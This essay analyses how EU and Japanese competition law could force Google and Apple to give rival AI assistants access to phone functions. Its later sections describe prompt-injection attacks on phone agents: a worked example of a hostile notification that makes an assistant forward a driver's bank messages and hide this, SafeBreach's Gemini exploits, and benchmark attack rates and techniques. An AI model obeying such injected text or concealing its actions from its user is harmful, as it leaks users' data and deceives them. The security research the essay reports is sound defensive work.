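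The act's first full year ends on 18 December 2026. In August, eight industry groups, including the Mobile Content Forum, said that the act was not achieving its purpose and called for proper enforcement, as reported in ケータイ Watch's *「スマホ新法」施行半年も代替アプリストア・決済浸透せず、MCFなどが法の適正な執行を訴え* (2026). Alternative app stores and payment systems had not caught on. The groups represent companies that want lower fees and easier terms, and their complaint was about stores and payments. The complaint is still a bad sign for assistants, because the act's provisions on stores and payments are more specific than Article 7(ii) and should have been easier to enforce.

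### Two EU decisions on iOS, neither written for assistants

In the EU, Article 6(7) has applied to Apple for as long as it has to Google, but the European Commission has never given Apple a list of assistant features like the one for Android. Its two specification decisions on Apple, adopted in March 2025, deal with other matters.

The first concerns devices that connect to an iPhone or iPad. Apple must make iOS work better with other companies' smartwatches, headphones and headsets, for example by letting notifications appear on a rival's watch. *Apple Appeals EU Digital Markets Act Interoperability Rules* (2025) also mentions faster data transfer and easier pairing. An assistant built into a pair of headphones may benefit from these measures, but they don't let an assistant on the phone read the screen or act in other apps.

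The second decision concerns the procedure for requesting access, and matters more for assistants. Apple had responded to the DMA by creating a form on which developers could ask for a function, and it judged the requests one by one. Kirkwood (2026), in *Civil Society Role Grows in EU’s DMA Case Against Apple*, explains what was wrong with this. Developers couldn't see in advance which features might be available, and had no guarantee of an answer or a date. Under the decision, Apple must

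- give developers better technical documentation on features it has not yet opened
- provide timelines, contact points and a way to track each request
- report figures such as the number of requests it approves
- offer a way to dispute its decisions
- meet a higher standard of proof when it rejects a request.

A company that wants its assistant to read the screen on European iPhones can use this procedure, but it is in a weaker position than it would be on Android, where the Commission has already decided which features Google must open and by when. On iOS, the company has to identify the feature, request access and perhaps contest a refusal. Apple's answer may depend on whether Siri uses the feature in the EU.

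### Apple's court challenge

Apple filed its challenge with the EU's General Court on 30 May 2025. MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025) gives case numbers T-354/25 and T-359/25 and lists Wi-Fi, audio switching and pairing among the measures Apple contests. The second case is about the request procedure.

Kirkwood sets out Apple's arguments in that case. The most ambitious is that Article 6(7) itself conflicts with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and with the principle of proportionality, under which a law may not restrict freedoms more than necessary. Apple also says that the Commission exceeded its powers in how it specified the duty, and misinterpreted Article 6(7) when it set requirements such as the timelines. The Commission answers that the DMA expressly allows it to specify these duties, and that none of the measures would let developers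 copy Apple's technology or see its source code.

The first argument could also affect Android, because the order on Gemini's features would lose its legal basis if the court found Article 6(7) invalid. The General Court did not rule on the article's validity in July 2026, when it dismissed Apple's challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper. Apple had argued that some of the obligations were illegal, but Law Society of Ireland's *EU court dismisses Apple core-service challenge* reports that the judges found the argument inadmissible because the provision lacked a direct legal connection with the designation. That obstacle should be smaller in the new cases, since the specification decisions rest directly on Article 6(7).

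A judgment in T-359/25 doesn't seem close. In May 2026 the court allowed the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that promotes free software, to intervene on the Commission's side. FSFE still had to write and submit its statement at that point, according to its *DMA* (2026). TechCentral.ie reported in July that the court had yet to rule on interoperability. The designation cases from 2023 took more than two and a half years, and at that pace a ruling would come around the end of 2027 at the earliest.

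### The AI features Apple has withheld in the EU

Apple has delayed AI features for European iPhones twice. The first time, Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, arrived in the EU in April 2025, about six months after its October 2024 release elsewhere, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026).

Apple announced the second delay, which affects Siri AI, on 8 June 2026, and gave no end date. European iPhone and iPad users also go without the features that come with the assistant, including new writing tools and a Siri mode in the camera. They can use Siri AI on a Mac or a Vision Pro headset, but not on an Apple Watch, because the watch needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI.

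Apple objects mainly to the timing. As the Commission interprets the DMA, other assistants would have to get access on the day Siri AI launched. Apple says the Commission accepted none of its proposals, including the gradual introduction of the Trusted System Agent.

The Commission disputes this account. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", since nothing in the DMA prohibits new products, according to AJC's *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), an Associated Press story. He said Apple asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a compliant solution, and the Commission refused because no other AI agent would have had an equal chance with iPhone users during that time. *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* includes a fuller transcript, in which he added that Apple had been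 "simply unable" to develop interoperability solutions that met essential EU standards of privacy and security.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Apple proposed to launch Siri AI at once and give rivals equivalent access gradually, which to a rival is an exemption for up to 18 months. The disagreement is over whether safety justifies this head start. Apple could have avoided it by delaying Siri AI worldwide until the intermediary was ready, but Siri AI was its most important AI product.

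The exception for the Mac shows that the duty to share keeps Siri AI off European iPhones. Article 6(7) binds Apple on iOS and iPadOS but not on the Mac, where Siri AI can launch without equal access for rivals. This is consistent with Apple's account that Siri AI is safe and other companies' access is dangerous, but it is equally consistent with Apple simply preferring not to share. BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU over the future* (2026) reports a similar doubt about Google. Experts interviewed by CNN agreed that outside access to the operating system could endanger security and privacy, but some doubted that privacy was Google's main motive for resisting.

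Withholding Siri AI also seems to limit what rivals can demand from Apple. If no Apple service on European iPhones can use a function, rivals have little basis for claiming it under Article 6(7). Apple can then treat everyone equally by giving nobody the function. This is probably the safest outcome for users' data, but the worst for anyone who wanted a better assistant. Google can't do this as easily because it would have to remove functions that Gemini already has on Android.

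Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter in a call with the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that Siri AI remained blocked afterwards.

### The EU and Japanese laws compared

The UK has its own regime for large platforms, but the steps it has published on Apple don't specifically address assistants. The British competition authority designated Apple's mobile platform in October 2025 and published commitments from Apple on interoperability and other matters in April 2026. In October 2026 it began consulting on access to the iPhone's short-range wireless chip, according to AiSeek's *英競争当局、アップルのモバイルプラットフォームに「戦略的市場地位」を指定* (2026), an automated news summary.

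The EU and Japan have the only two of these regimes with a binding duty of equal access to operating system functions.

| | EU: Article 6(7) DMA | Japan: Article 7(ii) MSCA |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The gatekeeper's own services or hardware can use a feature that runs through the operating system | The company uses a function for its own apps, and its conduct is highly likely to hinder equivalent use by others |
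| Scope | Services and hardware from other providers, on phones and on iPads | Apps from other businesses, on smartphones |
| Grounds for refusal | Integrity of the operating system and its features, through strictly necessary and proportionate measures | Cybersecurity, users' information, minors, physical safety of the phone or crime prevention, if no less restrictive means would do |
| Burden of proof | The gatekeeper must justify the restriction | The JFTC must show the likely hindrance, and the company must then prove its justification |

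The grounds for refusal would matter most for an assistant that asks to read the screen. In Japan, Apple can directly cite the protection of users' information and argue about the means of protecting it. In the EU, it has to present the same concern as a threat to the system's integrity, and the Commission interprets "integrity" narrowly.

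## What could users and rivals gain?

The EU and Japan make platform owners share functions because they expect competition to give people better assistants. For Android, the European Commission sketches the argument in its questions and answers, and Scott Morton develops it more fully. It has four steps:

1. Phones are a main route by which AI assistants reach people.
2. An assistant's access to the phone decides how useful it is there.
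3. The company that controls the operating system gains by keeping the best access for its own assistant.
4. The built-in assistant can therefore win even when a rival is better.

Economists call it foreclosure when a company controls something its rivals need and uses that control to keep them from customers. The evidence for foreclosure is much stronger for assistants that take actions on a phone than for those that only answer questions.

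### Do rivals need special access to reach people?

About 60% of European mobile users are on Android, and most people carry a single phone, so an AI company can hardly ignore Android. The European Commission considers Gemini "uniquely placed to become the leading AI offering on mobile devices".

ChatGPT has nevertheless grown very fast in the EU without Gemini's privileges. Its search feature had 11.2 million monthly users there in October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. Search Engine Journal reports about 159.1 million a year later, and OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, a sixteenfold rise in two years. OpenAI calculates the number only to meet a legal duty and doesn't separate phones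 from computers, but Google has clearly not shut it out of Europe.

Gemini has grown quickly too. It went from 90 million monthly users worldwide in October 2024 to more than 650 million a year later, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025). By August 2026 it had passed a billion, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). Android can't explain all of this growth, since Google credited a popular image generator with 23 million new users, and more than 100 million people use Gemini on Apple's iOS, where Google is a third-party developer.

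Even with equal access to Android, Google would also keep the advantage of reaching people in other ways. AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of its search engine, has more than a billion monthly users, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

### How one gap can undo the rest

The case for access is stronger when the user wants a task done. Like the taxi booking, a task can fail at any of the four stages: summoning, context, actions or resources.

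An assistant completes an errand only if all four stages succeed, so the success rates of the stages multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant gets each stage right 95% of the time and that failures at different stages are independent. It completes about 81% of its errands. A rival that is just as good at three stages but succeeds only half the time at the fourth completes about 43%. The rival's maker can't close that gap with a better model, because the model isn't causing the extra failures.

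An assistant that can't act leaves the main job undone, whereas awkward summoning only adds a few taps, and the user can often paste in missing context. The restricted features cover most of the access to context and all of the access to actions, so an assistant without a certificate could respond to its own wake word and run in the background but couldn't book the taxi.

Scott Morton accepts that rivals are not completely shut out, since people can install them as ordinary apps, but she thinks such apps are unlikely to succeed. Given ChatGPT's numbers, that claim is too strong for assistants in general, but it is more plausible for those that run errands.

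It is harder to say how many people want an assistant to carry out tasks in other apps. Google reports that Gemini can automate actions in more than 40 popular Android apps, but not how many people use this feature. It also reports that 63% of users talk to Gemini, and that one in five interactions with Gemini Live, its spoken conversation mode, involve the camera or a shared screen. Those habits make it valuable to have an assistant that is easy to summon, but they are weak evidence of demand for one that operates other apps.

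### What does Google gain by holding access back?

Scott Morton expects a feedback loop in which the assistant with the most users learns the most from them and improves fastest, until the market "tips" and rivals can't catch up. She believes this happened in search, where Google paid for default positions. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, put those payments at $26 billion a year.

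Using internal records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, the same economists estimated that access to Google's data would raise the rate at which people click on Bing's results from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work. Assistants may also differ from search engines, because an agent could learn more from a record of which taps completed an order than a search engine learns from another query. Still, the small estimated gain is a reason to doubt that AI services will tip as easily as Scott Morton fears.

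A platform owner can also lose by shutting rivals out. Scott Morton herself predicts that Apple may lose European customers if Android phones offer a choice of good assistants and iPhones don't. By that logic, Google has a reason to open Android without being ordered to. But it has reserved Computer Control for its own services, so either it expects to gain more from exclusivity or, as it says, it is worried about security.

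A deal that the Android order doesn't cover strengthens her argument. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple will base its next AI models on Gemini, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. Once Siri AI reaches European iPhones, Google's models could power the built-in assistants on nearly every phone in Europe. Scott Morton wants the Commission to investigate the deal, though she concedes that outsiders know too little about the contract to judge its effects.

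### Would people switch to a better product?

Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing whether a built-in product can outcompete a better one. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users, nearly all of whom used Google, and tracked their searches through a browser extension. When the researchers made Google users choose a search engine, 1.2% switched to Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users accepted. Of those who switched, 33% stayed with Bing once the payment ended and they could choose again. Two thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

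So Google's default position protected it mainly by keeping people from finding out what Bing was like. But this explains only part of Google's lead, since removing every such obstacle in the researchers' model raises Bing's share from 11% to only 24%. Three of the economists used to work at Microsoft Research, and one has consulted for Google.

This finding fits the case for access fairly well. People can find out how well ChatGPT answers questions by using it, but they can't find out how well it would carry out tasks on an Android phone while Android blocks it from doing them.

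### What earlier remedies achieved

Regulators have tried before to weaken the advantage of built-in products, mostly with choice screens, which make users pick a browser or search engine from a list. *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (Vasquez Duque, 2025) estimates the effect of the DMA's choice screens and of Microsoft's earlier one. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) compares remedies against Google in three places. Two studies of the DMA focus on particular products. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) examines the browser Firefox, and *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* (Pape and Rossi, 2026) examines online maps.

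| Remedy | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Browser choice screen on Windows, EU, 2010 | Internet Explorer's share fell by about 2 percentage points | Vasquez Duque |
| Changes to Google's search defaults, European Economic Area | Google's share fell by less than 1 point | Decarolis and colleagues |
| Changes to Google's search defaults, Russia and Turkey | Google's share fell by more than 10 points | Decarolis and colleagues |
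| DMA choice screens, EU, from March 2024 | Google Search's share fell by 0.56 points and Chrome's by 1.8 | Vasquez Duque |
| The same DMA screens, mobile browsers only | Firefox use rose by 113% on iOS and 12% on Android | Akesson and colleagues |
| Removal of clickable Google maps from desktop search results, EU, 2024 | No gain for rival map services | Pape and Rossi |

The results for Firefox and Chrome are compatible because Firefox had so few users on iPhones that it could double there without noticeably reducing any other browser's share. The studies also use different data. Vasquez Duque's data end in early 2025, while Akesson and colleagues follow daily Firefox users in 70 countries to the end of that year and find that the effect kept growing. Two of the Akesson team work for Mozilla, which makes Firefox and supplied the data.

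The averages in the study by Akesson and colleagues imply that the choice screens brought Firefox about one million extra daily users. PPC Land (2026), covering a paper on EU digital sovereignty by the Antwerp law professor Jan Blockx, credited the same study with an estimate of six million additional users, but the study contains no such figure. It appears to come from Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later*, which counts the times people picked Firefox on a choice screen. Some of those people may have used Firefox already, picked it on two devices or gone back to their old browser. Google's share of search is still around 90%.

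A remedy's effect depends heavily on how the gatekeeper carries it out. Apple showed its browser screen to existing iPhone owners, while Google showed its mobile screen mainly on new devices, which Akesson and colleagues think helps explain the gap between 113% and 12%. ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to the EC on Google non compliance with the DMA* (2025) complained that Google had failed to show the screens on all the older Android devices the law covers, and had stopped search apps from prompting users to switch. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Alphabet’s Second DMA Compliance Workshop*, Google later reported that choice screens had appeared on 472 million devices, including desktops. Google will have similar discretion over the AI features, since it designs the interfaces and drafts the certification terms.

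The big shifts in Russia and Turkey didn't come from choice screens alone. As Vasquez Duque explains, Turkey had no choice screen. It stopped Google from requiring exclusive placement on phones, and Huawei then made the Russian search engine Yandex its default. Russia combined a choice screen with similar limits on Google's contracts, and Yandex was already strong there.

Choice screens offer people products they could already install. The Android order changes what those products can do, so its effect could be much larger, and choice screens are only a rough guide to it. The DMA's duty to open messaging services is a closer parallel, and progress there has been slow. PPC Land reports that limited links between WhatsApp and two small messaging apps began only in November 2025.

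Market share is a poor measure of what users gain. Allcott and colleagues calculate that making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points but leave the average user $73 a year worse off, because many people would be stuck with a search engine they like less. They estimate that removing the obstacles to switching would be worth about $6 a year to each user. Nobody has yet reliably estimated the gains from a choice of assistants. People might benefit from using one for travel and another for their smart home, or from getting live translation in a language Google serves badly. Even people who never leave Gemini would gain if competition pushed Google to improve it.

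### Would competition make assistants safer?

Mozilla wants the Commission to apply the existing DMA to AI, and says privacy, security and competition don't always have to be traded off against each other. How far this is true of assistants depends on the safety gain in question.

The best-supported gain is replacing improvised methods with official ones. Home Assistant's wake-word workaround was less private than Android's own method. This is only one case, but the technical difference is concrete. The same may not hold for reading screens or operating apps, where the official method may give an assistant far more power than any workaround did.

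Local processing also has a sound rationale, because data that stays on the phone can't leak from a company's servers. The order lets rivals run their own models on the phone as efficiently as Google does, but nothing requires them to. Scott Morton points out that some companies rely on powerful phones and others on cheap phones and the cloud, which affects privacy. Someone who buys an expensive phone but installs a cloud-based assistant gets little privacy from the hardware.

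There is less reason to expect assistants to compete on privacy. The European Commission says users will be able to choose services with better privacy and security, and in its DMA review it treats high refusal rates for data sharing as an early sign that people exercise their rights. But people can refuse with one tap, and most lack the knowledge to compare the privacy of two assistants. Allcott and colleagues secretly made Bing worse for some participants by reversing the order of its results. Participants rated it lower, but the researchers found no statistically significant fall in its use, though they could not rule out a drop of up to 9 points. People may be even slower to leave an assistant with weak privacy, because they cannot see that weakness.

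Supporters also argue that Europe would depend less on one supplier. In an example from Blockx's paper, as PPC Land recounts it, Microsoft cancelled the email address of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor after the United States sanctioned him, and the court later moved to German open-source software. With several capable assistants available, people could leave Gemini if Google failed to fix a serious flaw, and a single flaw would reach fewer phones at once. But a person who installs three assistants and gives them all deep access is exposed to the flaws of all three.

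### Who pays for access, and who benefits most?

According to PPC Land's (2026) report on the July decisions, Google must provide the Android access for free, while the Commission's parallel order on search data lets it recover its added costs and earn a capped return. The complaint that rivals will free-ride on Google's investment is therefore stronger for Android than for search. Scott Morton writes that the Android measures don't impose prices, but requiring free access sets the price at zero. The best reply is that Google had already built most of these functions for Gemini and has good reason to keep doing so. That reply doesn't apply to concurrent wake words, which Google would have to build largely for other companies.

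Google may also invent less, or launch less in Europe, if rivals get each new function on the same day as Gemini. Bauer, Pandya and Sharma warn in *EU Export of Regulatory Overreach* that rules like the DMA may deter investment and hold back technology. Esade, a Spanish business school, argues more mildly for tailoring interoperability duties more closely to the circumstances. Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI from European iPhones is the most direct evidence of this risk. Scott Morton doubts that Apple will want to hold out for long in such a large market. Even if she is right, Europeans will have waited for the feature, and that delay should count against the mandate.

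Blockx raises a longer-term objection, according to PPC Land. If software makers get everything they need from Android and iOS, they have less reason to support a new operating system, so mandated access can entrench those two platforms. This is a known problem in telecoms and energy regulation. It probably matters less here, because the alternatives to Android and iOS are already so small that the mandate has little competition to discourage.

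Large AI companies will probably gain the most. Bostoen, a competition law scholar at Tilburg University, argues that mainly the big American firms have the resources to exploit openings under the DMA. OpenAI already has the users and can afford certification. Small developers can still benefit, as Home Assistant should. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, hopes that strong enforcement will make room for European alternatives. Scott Morton goes further and expects entrepreneurs to locate in Europe, which now receives 6% of global funding for AI start-ups, compared with 61% for the United States. But Article 6(7) gives the same access to any company that serves European users, whether it is based in San Francisco or Paris. For users, the quality of an assistant matters more than where its maker is based.

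Google's Kent Walker wrote that rival assistants "already safely access Android's capabilities", with phone makers helping to vet them, as PPC Land reports. Whether or not this vetting makes phones safer, Yandex's gains in Turkey show that a deal with a manufacturer can help a rival reach users. But an AI company has to persuade each manufacturer, probably pay for the position and perhaps outbid Google, which few start-ups could do. These deals also don't help a user who wants a different assistant from the one the manufacturer picked. The July order leaves the deals in place and gives that user another option.

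## How can an assistant with access to the whole phone cause harm?

An assistant that can read messages and operate other apps can harm its user in four ways: an outsider can manipulate an honest assistant, the company that supplies it can abuse the access, the assistant can make a mistake, or it can knowingly exceed its instructions. These call for different remedies. Vetting suppliers, for example, does little to stop a model from misreading a text message, and a dishonest supplier can abuse its access however reliable the model is.

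The evidence is strongest for manipulation, largely because researchers can test it easily. They can write a hostile message, give it to an agent and watch what the agent does.

### Why an assistant may follow a stranger's instructions

A language model reads one long sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched, such as an email. Developers put markers between these parts and train the model to give the user's words more weight than the email's. But the markers are tokens too, and the extra weight is only a tendency the model has learned from examples, with nothing to enforce it.

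Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats what a visitor typed as a command. Today's language models have no separate channel for data.

Even a model that could always identify the source of a piece of text would still have the harder task of deciding whether to follow it, because users often want an assistant to act on what a message asks. A user who says "Sort out what my landlord wants" is asking the assistant to treat the landlord's email as instructions. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) tested this ambiguity by asking phone agents to summarise a grocery list in which one entry told the reader to look up the phone's build number and report it. MobileRun, one of the two agent programs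 tested, followed that instruction in 90% of trials with each of two language models.

In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) writes that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case, though defences against specific cases are getting much better. A reader commented that this may hold only for models that read a single undifferentiated stream of text, and that other designs seem possible. The reader has a point, but Google and its rivals are building their assistants on current models.

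### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The harm a hidden instruction can cause depends on what the model can access and do. A chatbot that only summarises web pages may give a false summary. To steal data, an attacker needs an agent that can access private data, read content that outsiders can write, and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The attacker's instruction reaches the model through the outside content, so removing any one of the three abilities stops the theft.

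An assistant that runs errands on a phone will usually have all three. The Android features in the Commission's order supply them as follows.

| Android feature | Private data | Content outsiders can write | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised access to apps' data | Yes | Yes, where apps share messages or invitations | No |
| Context-aware intelligence | Yes | Yes, such as a chat on the screen | No |
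| Ambient data | Yes | Yes, anything shown on the screen or said nearby | No |
| Structured integration | Yes, through apps such as Gmail | Yes, through the same apps | Yes, such as "send a message" |
| Screen automation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Screen automation alone can supply the whole combination. An agent that operates a chat app sees the user's conversations, reads what strangers have written and can send messages. Background execution adds none of these three abilities, but it lets the agent keep working while the phone is locked and the user isn't watching.

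The three ingredients are hard to separate on a phone because an inbox is both private data and outside content. Anyone who knows a person's number can put text on their phone. The assistant may also be able to send data out without relying on Android's features. If it can open web pages, its request for a page can carry data to whoever runs the site. An assistant that receives only the screen stream, for which Google may not demand a certificate, could therefore still have all three ingredients.

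Some harms don't require the full combination. To make an agent pay the wrong person or unlock a door, an attacker only needs the agent to read their message and be able to take that action.

### How one message could do it

Suppose a woman is driving and asks her assistant to read out her notifications and deal with anything urgent. The assistant can search her messages and use her chat and payment apps. One notification, from an unknown number, looks like a delivery notice but also contains instructions for any assistant that reads it.

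1. The phone displays the notification. The sender needed only her number.
2. The assistant fetches her notifications, and the stranger's text joins her request in the model's input.
3. The model takes the hidden instructions as part of dealing with urgent matters. It plans to find recent messages from her bank and forward them.
4. The assistant searches the messages and sends them through the chat app. She has given it permission to do both, so Android has no obvious reason to object.
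5. The assistant reads her a summary that leaves out the forwarding, because the hidden instructions also asked for that.

The same message could instead contain an instruction to make a payment. That would often be harder to carry out because many payment apps require a fingerprint or code that the agent can't supply, but an app that allows small payments without either would lack this protection.

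### What SafeBreach did with Gemini

A researcher at the security company SafeBreach, Or Yair, showed that Gemini was open to this kind of attack. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that hostile notifications from messaging apps, including WhatsApp, Slack and SMS, could take over parts of a user's conversation with Gemini. Yair made Gemini operate smart-home devices, such as connected windows, and start a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video. He also made it read out invented messages as if they came from the victim's contacts.

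Some of the effects lasted. Yair got Gemini to store false information in its long-term memory and to schedule a task that read the user's recent messages every evening. Because that memory is tied to the user's Google account, a notification on a phone could also affect Gemini on a tablet or smart speaker.

SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, a separate filter that screens text for attacks, had stopped the attacks Yair described. SafeBreach published its findings only after the fix. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique against real victims. SafeBreach sells security testing, so it gains from alarming findings, but Google acknowledged this one.

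Google had already strengthened Gemini's defences after SafeBreach attacked it through calendar invitations, but Yair got past them within months. The target was Google's own assistant on Android, so the result applies to phones without extrapolating from a laboratory test. It does not show how much rival assistants would add to such risks.

### How often do attacks work?

One researcher's success doesn't show how often attacks succeed. The largest body of evidence on that comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results.

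The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent was doing a task for a user, such as checking email, running a smart home or fixing software. Participants could write text in one place that an attacker could plausibly control, such as an email or a product review. To succeed, they generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, they had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

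Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%). Every model failed at least once. The success rate was 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates for the other eight were in between, with OpenAI's GPT-5 models towards the lower end.

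In eight of the scenarios, agents operated a graphical interface with mouse and keyboard, which is the closest match to screen automation on a phone. The rate in these scenarios was 1.1% for Opus 4.5 and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many participants exploited the missing boundary between instructions and data by faking the markers that separate parts of the model's input, or by inventing earlier exchanges in which the user seemed to agree to the action.

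The competition was in some ways easier for attackers than real life. Attackers could see the agent's conversation so far and knew which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked for extra filters to be switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are to a single message.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) argues that even a 0.5% rate is serious when an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. However, the rate applies only to attacks, and nearly all of those inputs will be harmless. Dziemian wrote the summary for Gray Swan, which sells protection against such attacks.

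But it can also understate the danger, because a real attacker can practise on their own phone until a message works, then send it to everyone who uses the same assistant. When the organisers replayed successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the toughest target, also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A wider choice of assistants would therefore give less protection against a strong attack than one might hope.

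These models are now old. Gray Swan has held the competition repeatedly since then, including in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Even in the original study, 16% of the replayed attacks succeeded against Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Agents under attack on phones

In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents in 13 real Android apps on simulated phones. They set 142 tasks in which the user asked for something harmless and the agent came across hostile instructions on the way, for example in a text message, web page, calendar entry or file. They then checked the state of the phone for harm, such as an email sent to the attacker, and used a language model to judge unclear cases.

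| Agent's model | Attack fully or partly succeeded | Agent resisted and finished the task | Tasks in which it never reached the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.9% | 30.0% | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 | 51.6% | 46.8% | 18 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.2% | 43.2% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 44.2% | 22 |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 | 44.3% | 50.9% | 36 |
| MAI-UI | 40.4% | 47.2% | 53 |

The percentages exclude tasks in which the agent never reached the attack. The last two models, built specifically for operating screens, had the lowest rates, but Chen and colleagues suspect this is partly because they also got lost most often.

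Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 1.0% of attempts in the Gray Swan competition and 47.5% in tests by Chen and colleagues. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what was counted. The competition counted every attempt, including a beginner's first try, and usually required the agent to conceal what it had done. Chen and colleagues used attacks they had written for each task, required no concealment and counted partial success. If only fully completed attacks count, Sonnet's rate in their tests falls to 33%. Neither study measures the chance that a hostile text will hijack somebody's phone, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that an attack is much harder to resist when it blends into an ordinary errand.

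Emails and text messages worked well against all four general-purpose models. Instructions that would cause financial harm worked much less well, except against Gemini 3 Pro. This fits the example of the driver, whose assistant would be more likely to leak her messages than to empty her account.

Deivasigamani and colleagues tested attacks through notifications, which the study didn't cover, on physical phones. They tried nine kinds of attack on MobileRun and a second agent program, Mobile-Use, with the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. With Gemma, an instruction in a notification succeeded in 80% of trials in both programs. With Qwen, it succeeded in 25% of trials in MobileRun and never in Mobile-Use. Across all the attacks, the success rate ranged from 15% to 82%, depending on the program and model.

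These samples are small, with five trials for each set-up, and the attacker was only trying to get the phone's build number. An agent that sent this might still refuse to send a password. But the differences in results are informative, because the same attacks on the same phones had very different results depending on who had built the agent and which model it used.

Deivasigamani and colleagues also hid instructions in text that an app supplies for screen readers but doesn't display. Both programs read the screen mainly through this text, so the agent received instructions that were invisible to its user. Giving the agent screenshots as well didn't reliably help. Android's Computer Control may present screens to agents differently, so this finding is less certain to apply there than the one on notifications.

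### What the best defences achieve

The simplest defence is to warn the model. When Chen and colleagues added an instruction to treat everything in the phone's apps as untrusted, the attacks' success rate fell from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Much of the drop came from agents giving up. Qwen resisted the attack but failed to finish the user's task in 20 cases, up from 2.

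Training helps far more. Schneier quotes results that Anthropic published in July 2026 for Claude Opus 5. A single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as significantly more robust than Sol.

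Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and such scores depend heavily on the test. In its results, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least. OpenAI's test reversed that order, with attacks succeeding on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, attacks typed into the chat succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time, so an agent is much more vulnerable to attacks in the content it fetches.

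Attacks also succeed more often when an agent operates a screen. VentureBeat reports that early in 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Later models are probably better, but a phone agent that taps through other developers' apps also works through a graphical interface, where attacks are harder to resist.

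According to VentureBeat, Google didn't publish a comparable figure for Gemini 3, so it's hard to compare rivals' assistants with Google's, which already has this access.

A defence that works against known attacks can still fail against someone who studies it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences against attackers who adapted to them, including human competitors, and found that the defences failed. For this reason, Willison (2026) still advises against using newer models where an injected instruction could do irreversible damage, though he accepts that they are much harder to attack. He was writing about a challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed, and he pointed out that a more sophisticated attacker might have succeeded. On a phone, his advice would rule out unsupervised payments much more readily than drafting replies.

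### When the supplier is the problem

These defences don't help if the company behind the assistant wants the data for itself, and that company need not be a criminal operation. A struggling start-up might sell its recordings, or a large company might use them for advertising under terms few users have read.

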